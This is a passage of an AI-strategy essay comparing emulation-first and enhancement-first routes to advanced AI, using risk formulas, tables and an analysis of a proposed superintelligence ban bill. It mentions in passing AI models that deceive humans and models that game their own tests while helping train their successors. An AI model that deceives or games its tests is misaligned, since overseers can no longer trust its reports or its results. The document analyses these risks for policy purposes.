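He finds some reassurance in Hanson's predictions. Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today. On weaker evidence, he also expects them to obey the law more, coordinate better and prepare more for disasters. All of these traits could help with AI safety. But an economy of emulations would also be much more competitive, so firms might race to build AI and treat safeguards as optional.

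Competition would probably favor the useful traits more than the ethical ones. An employer benefits from a worker who makes few mistakes and can be trusted with money. It benefits less from one who refuses to work on a dangerous project, and it could replace that worker with a copy of someone more willing. Hanson's predictions therefore give some reason to expect emulations to be competent, but little reason to expect them to be ethical.

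Eth also notes that Hanson's economy would take time to develop. Emulations would have to become cheaper than human workers before any more powerful AI arrived. If the second transition came soon after the first, carefully chosen emulations might still be in charge, but they would have little time to make AI safer. If it came much later, they would have more time, but they would also be more likely to be replaced because of market pressure. A government could try to get the benefits of a long gap by licensing uploads and limiting copies. It would already have a reason to monitor large computers, because criminals could use them to imprison emulated people, and this monitoring would also make a dangerous AI harder to hide.

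### Comparing the two orders

A short calculation shows how much safer emulations would have to make the second transition. Let d be the chance of catastrophe if trained models become advanced AI first. Let e be the chance of catastrophe from the arrival of emulation, and f the chance of catastrophe from the later AI if the world gets through the arrival of emulation safely. Emulation first is better when

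**e + (1 − e)f < d**

The second term includes (1 − e) because the later AI can cause a catastrophe only if emulation has not already caused one.

All the numbers below are illustrative. If d is 20% and e is 5%, f must be below about 15.8%. Emulated people would have to reduce the later risk by about a fifth to offset the risk they add. The table gives the threshold for f under other assumptions, including the 10% risk from trained models used in earlier examples.

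| First to arrive | Risk on arrival (e) | Highest acceptable f if d = 20% | Highest acceptable f if d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 5% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| A more dangerous emulation | 10% | 11.1% | None |
| Enhanced humans | 1% | 19.2% | 9.1% |

People who think trained models are fairly safe therefore have the least reason to want emulation to come first. The threshold is easiest to meet for enhanced humans because their arrival would add little risk of a sudden catastrophe.

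The comparison assumes that a safe AI would prevent any later catastrophe from emulation. If emulation still carried a 2% risk after trained models had arrived safely, the total risk of developing trained models first would be 21.6%, and the threshold for f would rise from 15.8% to 17.5%.

Promoting emulation could also backfire if, as described earlier, it led to brain-inspired AI first. Suppose f is 10%, so that emulation first has a total risk of 14.5%. Let q be the chance that the effort produces brain-inspired AI first, with a total risk of 35%. The effort is worthwhile when

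**(1 − q) × 14.5% + q × 35% < 20%**

The benefit disappears once q exceeds about 27%.

This version assumes that the effort always changes which route comes first, although trained models would probably come first anyway. The same break-even point applies to cases where the order changes. Getting emulation first instead of trained models lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5.5 percentage points, while getting brain-inspired AI first raises it by 15. The effort must therefore raise the chance of emulation coming first by at least 2.7 times as much as it raises the chance of brain-inspired AI coming first. A program that added two percentage points to emulation's chance and one to brain-inspired AI's would raise the risk of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points.

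No one has good estimates for any of these numbers, but the calculation helps explain why Bostrom and Eth can agree about the second transition and still prefer different orders. Eth expects f to be far below d, while Bostrom is less sure of this and worries more about q.

### Can anyone still change the order?

Extra money for emulation is unlikely to put it ahead of trained models. At the 2026 memo's rate of nine days sooner for every $100 million, bringing emulation forward by ten years would cost about $40 billion, even if later spending worked as well as the first $100 million. Ten years might not be enough, given how far ahead trained models are.

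The most likely second transition is therefore from trained models to something more powerful, perhaps a new kind of digital AI. Here e is the risk from the first advanced models and f is the risk from their successors. Aligned models could help developers make the next ones safe, as Eth hoped emulated people would. But if models that game their own tests helped train their successors, f could be higher than without their help. Work on today's models can reduce both e and f, which is another reason to give these models priority.

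Governments would probably have to stop work on trained models for decades for emulation or enhanced humans to come first. Some people in government and industry now support at least a shorter stop. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed bans on superintelligence. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites statements by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic that they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined.

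### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. Whether it would change which route comes first depends on which routes it covers.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, applies the ban to any "artificial intelligence system" that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. The ban also covers AI systems able to disempower humanity. The bill they later introduced seems to set a higher threshold. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's first test as beating human performance in most domains or tasks.

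This difference matters for emulations because an accurate copy of an ordinary person running at ordinary speed would match human performance without exceeding it. The original summary would cover that copy if it counts as an AI system, but a rule about beating humans might not. A copy that ran at five times human speed would be easier to include.

The bill also bans "precursor" traits, which are features that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the ability to deceive humans. Almost any emulated adult could deceive someone,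 so even an emulation of ordinary intelligence would probably be banned if the law treated it as an AI system.

The sponsors' summary does not define "artificial intelligence system" or mention emulations, living tissue or hybrids. A 2020 US law defines AI as a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. If the bill's term has a similar meaning, an emulation would probably qualify because it is software, although its lawyers could argue that it sets its own objectives. An enhanced person would not qualify, and neurons connected to a chip might or might not.

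The pause works differently because it depends on computing power. Stan reports that it would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Engineers who build an emulation from a scan might argue that they had not trained it. But a working emulation keeps learning, so a regulator could decide that running it counts as training. The brute-force program described in the 2026 memo would update 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. At one operation per update, it would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 68 days.

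| Route | Permanent bans | Temporary pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models and brain-inspired AI | Yes, if they have the listed abilities | Yes, above the limit |
| Whole brain emulation | Probably | Unclear |
| Cultured neurons | Unclear, and today's cultures lack the listed abilities | Very unlikely |
| Enhanced humans | No | No |
| Hybrids | Probably, through the digital part | Only if training the digital part took enough computing power |

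If this reading is right, the Act would not help emulation overtake trained models, because it would ban both. Supporters of emulation would need an exemption for accurate copies of people. Lawmakers would have to write that exemption narrowly, since a company could otherwise describe its brain-inspired AI as an imperfect emulation. Human enhancement is the route most likely to gain from the Act, because it could continue while the others stopped.

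The temporary pause would probably be too short to change the order by itself. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years but should not take decades. Any lasting effect would come from the permanent bans, but a later Congress could repeal them.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass under Republican control, although several employees of AI companies support it. Roll Call reports that President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI and describes its development as a race with China. Casar acknowledged that critics also object to a US pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would not depend on one. Without an agreement,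 the ban might change which country builds advanced AI first without changing which route produces it first.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus objects to a permanent ban by one country but is open to a temporary pause. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he suggests the pause might last several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. Such a pause could make trained models safer, but it would end long before anyone was likely to emulate a human.

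The possibility of a long pause should therefore change priorities only slightly. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a decades-long pause, and emulation comes first in half of those cases. That would add 2.5 percentage points to emulation's p, leaving it far below the roughly 27% it needed in the earlier example.

### Pausing to make people more capable

Some people want a long pause so that humans can become more intelligent before they build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for halting AI development worldwide and using the time to enhance humans. Eth makes the smaller claim that enhancing people with neural probes could make alignment mistakes less likely.

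The argument is that today's researchers may not be capable enough to align a superintelligence, however long they work on it, so a pause alone would only postpone the catastrophe. Enhanced researchers might succeed. In the earlier calculation, they would only have to reduce the later risk from 20% to 19.2% to justify the risk they pose themselves.

The time required is the biggest problem. Children born through embryo selection would need about 25 years to grow up and train as researchers, so the pause would have to last through at least six US presidential elections. If an international agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 28% chance of lasting 25 years. Even at 2% a year, it would have about a 40% chance of collapsing in that time.

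A failed pause could leave the world worse off. If the computing power that a fixed sum buys kept growing by 50% a year, it would be about 25,000 times greater after 25 years. The first developer to resume work could then make a sudden leap, a danger that Bostrom and Eth call a "hardware overhang". A safer agreement would limit chip production and data centers as well as training, but more industries would have a reason to oppose it.

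Waiting also exposes people to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Bostrom judged these smaller than the danger from AI. Kenzi Amodei questions this in *Superintelligence 27*. Astronomers see no sign of civilizations spreading through space, so something may usually stop them. A runaway AI is a poor explanation, because it would probably spread visibly itself. Other risks, including ones nobody has thought of, could therefore be larger than they seem. This is weak evidence, since the obstacle could be one that humanity has already passed, such as the difficulty of life beginning at all.

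In an example with invented numbers, a 0.1% yearly chance of another catastrophe adds up to about 2.5% over 25 years. Enhanced researchers would then have to reduce the risk from AI to below about 17.1%, instead of 19.2%, for the wait to be worthwhile. At 1% a year, the chance of another catastrophe alone would exceed 20% over the same period, and no improvement in AI safety could justify the wait.

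People who care mainly about those alive today have another reason not to wait, as described earlier. But *Superintelligence 27* points out that their preference for speed should weaken as life extension becomes more likely, because people who expect to live for centuries have more to lose from a catastrophe.

Enhancement may not be the best use of the time, either. Ordinary researchers would also have 25 years to work on alignment, and they could start immediately on existing models. Enhancement would help only if the remaining problems are too hard for ordinary researchers, or if enhanced people would solve them much sooner once they grew up. A government that managed to secure a long pause could fund both, but ordinary alignment research would produce results even if the pause lasted only five years.
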